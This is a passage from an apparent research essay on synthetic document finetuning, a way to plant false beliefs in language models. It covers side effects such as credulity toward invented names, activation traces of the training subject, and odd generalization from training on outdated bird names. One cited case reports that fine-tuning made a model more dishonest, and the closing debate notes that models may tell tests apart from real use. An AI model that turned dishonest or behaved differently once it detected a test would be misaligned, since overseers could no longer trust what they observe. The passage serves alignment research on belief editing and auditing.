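In the largest model tested, the 284-billion-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ordinary SDF raised belief in famous fictional names by less than one point and belief in made-up names from 5.7% to 15.4%. Larger models may be better protected, but this one also absorbed the intended beliefs less strongly, so the comparison with smaller models isn't quite fair.

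Sutradhar and Roger used the same question to compare ordinary SDF with their trained tag in Qwen3-8B. They paired each fictional name with a real one of the same type, such as the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy, so that a model couldn't score well just by treating rivers as more credible than companies.

| P(real) | Unmodified | SDF on one fact | Trained tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction, such as Hogwarts | 0.2% | 6.3% | 0.9% |
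| Invented names | 0.8% | 34.3% | 11.6% |

All three kinds of model still rated real names at about 95% or higher on average. Almost all the damage came from models starting to treat invented names as real. The tag-trained model may have done better partly because its training data included ordinary questions with the original model's own answers.

One of the better tests for role play is to ask the model to leave the fiction and say which details of its article are real. Reality drift weakens this test, because a model that marks Johnson's refusal as real may now accept many other false claims too. The researcher should therefore also ask about a few invented items that appear in neither the training documents nor the article, such as a made-up golf tournament. If the model accepts the refusal but rejects the tournament, general credulity is unlikely to be why it accepted the refusal.

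### Golf on the mind

Fine-tuning can leave a model preoccupied with its training subject even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured this on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. At each position, they averaged the change in the model's activations:

δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

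When they converted δ into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were related to the training subject at the most revealing position. They could also amplify the effect by adding a multiple of δ to the activations while the model wrote. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on false baking advice responded with a method for baking cakes.

As a test of how much this reveals, GPT-5 received the results and could send five prompts to each of 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had false facts injected by SDF. It identified the general subject of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% when it had 50 prompts but not the results.

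Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model leans towards a subject that all its training documents share. They tested this by replacing the part of each activation that lies along δ with the unmodified model's version:

h_new = P h_before + (I − P) h_after, where P = δδᵀ ÷ ‖δ‖²

I is the identity matrix, so only the component along δ changes. This change made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents. In two of the three models tested, it also made them better at predicting ordinary web text, as we would expect if they had overfit.

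Mixing in web text sharply reduced the traces, even at one page for every ten synthetic documents. At two pages per document, amplifying δ had almost no more effect than it would in an unmodified model. The web text also made the models absorb the false facts less well. This effect was largest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the smallest amount of web text had already reduced the traces to the unmodified model's level.

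These traces were generally clearest in the first few tokens, so a slight lean towards golf in a story's opening sentence could bring Johnson into a text that wouldn't otherwise have mentioned him. A researcher with access to the activations could remove δ and generate the scenarios again. If the new season previews still don't name Johnson as champion, the false history doesn't depend on the preoccupation. If they name him again, the result is harder to interpret, because δ may also carry part of the injected fact.

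### Old bird names

Some side effects are so unrelated to the training data that nobody would think to include a control for them. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, an effect they called weird generalization. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) includes this among several dozen known cases. In another of those cases, training on data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

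The bird names plausibly have this effect because they are most common in texts from that century. A model can predict them by learning the names alone, or by writing as a person of that period would. Other researchers attribute such effects to ordinary learning from the data or to how models arrange concepts internally.

This is a real risk for altered histories set further back than Johnson's. Suppose a researcher injects a false result for the 1860 American presidential election, using synthetic newspaper reports in the prose of the day. If the model then writes a story set in 1900 with no telephones, the cause may be the old-fashioned prose rather than the false election result. Asking the model what year it is, without mentioning history, would be a quick check. Writing some of the documents as modern textbooks would also help.

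Reading the documents in advance is an unreliable way to predict such effects. Ye and colleagues built an automated search that found 6,575 small sets of ordinary-looking questions and answers with unexpected effects, across eight behaviours. Machine learning researchers were given 64 datasets and, in 63% of trials, correctly predicted a behaviour that the dataset caused, against 50% for guessing. A frontier language model was right in 86%. The search targeted surprising cases, so these figures don't show how often an ordinary SDF dataset has such effects. Still, asking a strong model to suggest extra controls seems worthwhile.

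Ye and colleagues count a behaviour as a side effect only if the fine-tuned model's score exceeds the top of the 95% confidence interval for the unmodified model. A researcher who checks dozens of controls this way should expect one or two to exceed that limit by chance, and should retest those on fresh outputs.

### Whether models learn to distrust their developers

When Wang and colleagues published their SDF method, a critic objected that misleading models on purpose would set them against their developers and make them more paranoid. The critic also expected the beliefs to be brittle, like those of Soviet party members who could repeat what *Pravda* printed without quite believing it.

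One researcher who developed the method replied that the first two concerns apply to widely deployed models, not to copies used in experiments. Model developers could also disclose using the technique without revealing which facts were false. The researcher compared this to a virology professor who tells students on the first day that the course contains some errors, included to hinder anyone who wants to build a weapon. Most students would presumably still trust the professor about other things. On brittleness, the researcher replied that the documents resemble web pages and don't train the assistant to recite anything, and that models warned about the technique still couldn't pick out the false beliefs.

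The critic doubted that research and deployment could be kept separate. Safety experiments often try to make a test look like real use, so a deployed model can't be sure which situation it is in. If developers disclose false training in only one of the two, the model can tell which one is the test. If they don't, its distrust may spread to both. The critic also distinguished fine-tuning from original training, where falsehoods from the web are unavoidable. Fine-tuning is closer to direct instruction, and admitting to lies there might lead a model to doubt everything it learns through fine-tuning.

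The developer partly conceded the point about deployed models, adding that laboratories already tell research models many lies in prompts. Lying to models matters most if developers later want to make agreements with them and need to be believed. The developer still recommended caution in using the technique outside research, and disclosure of any such use.

Nothing in the exchange measured distrust. The 8B model's lower ratings for true statements could equally be an early sign of distrust or a result of general damage, and the models that came to believe in Harry Potter were, if anything, more trusting. A more direct test would put a new, true statement from the developer in the prompt and compare how often models trained on false documents rely on it with how often models trained on true documents do.
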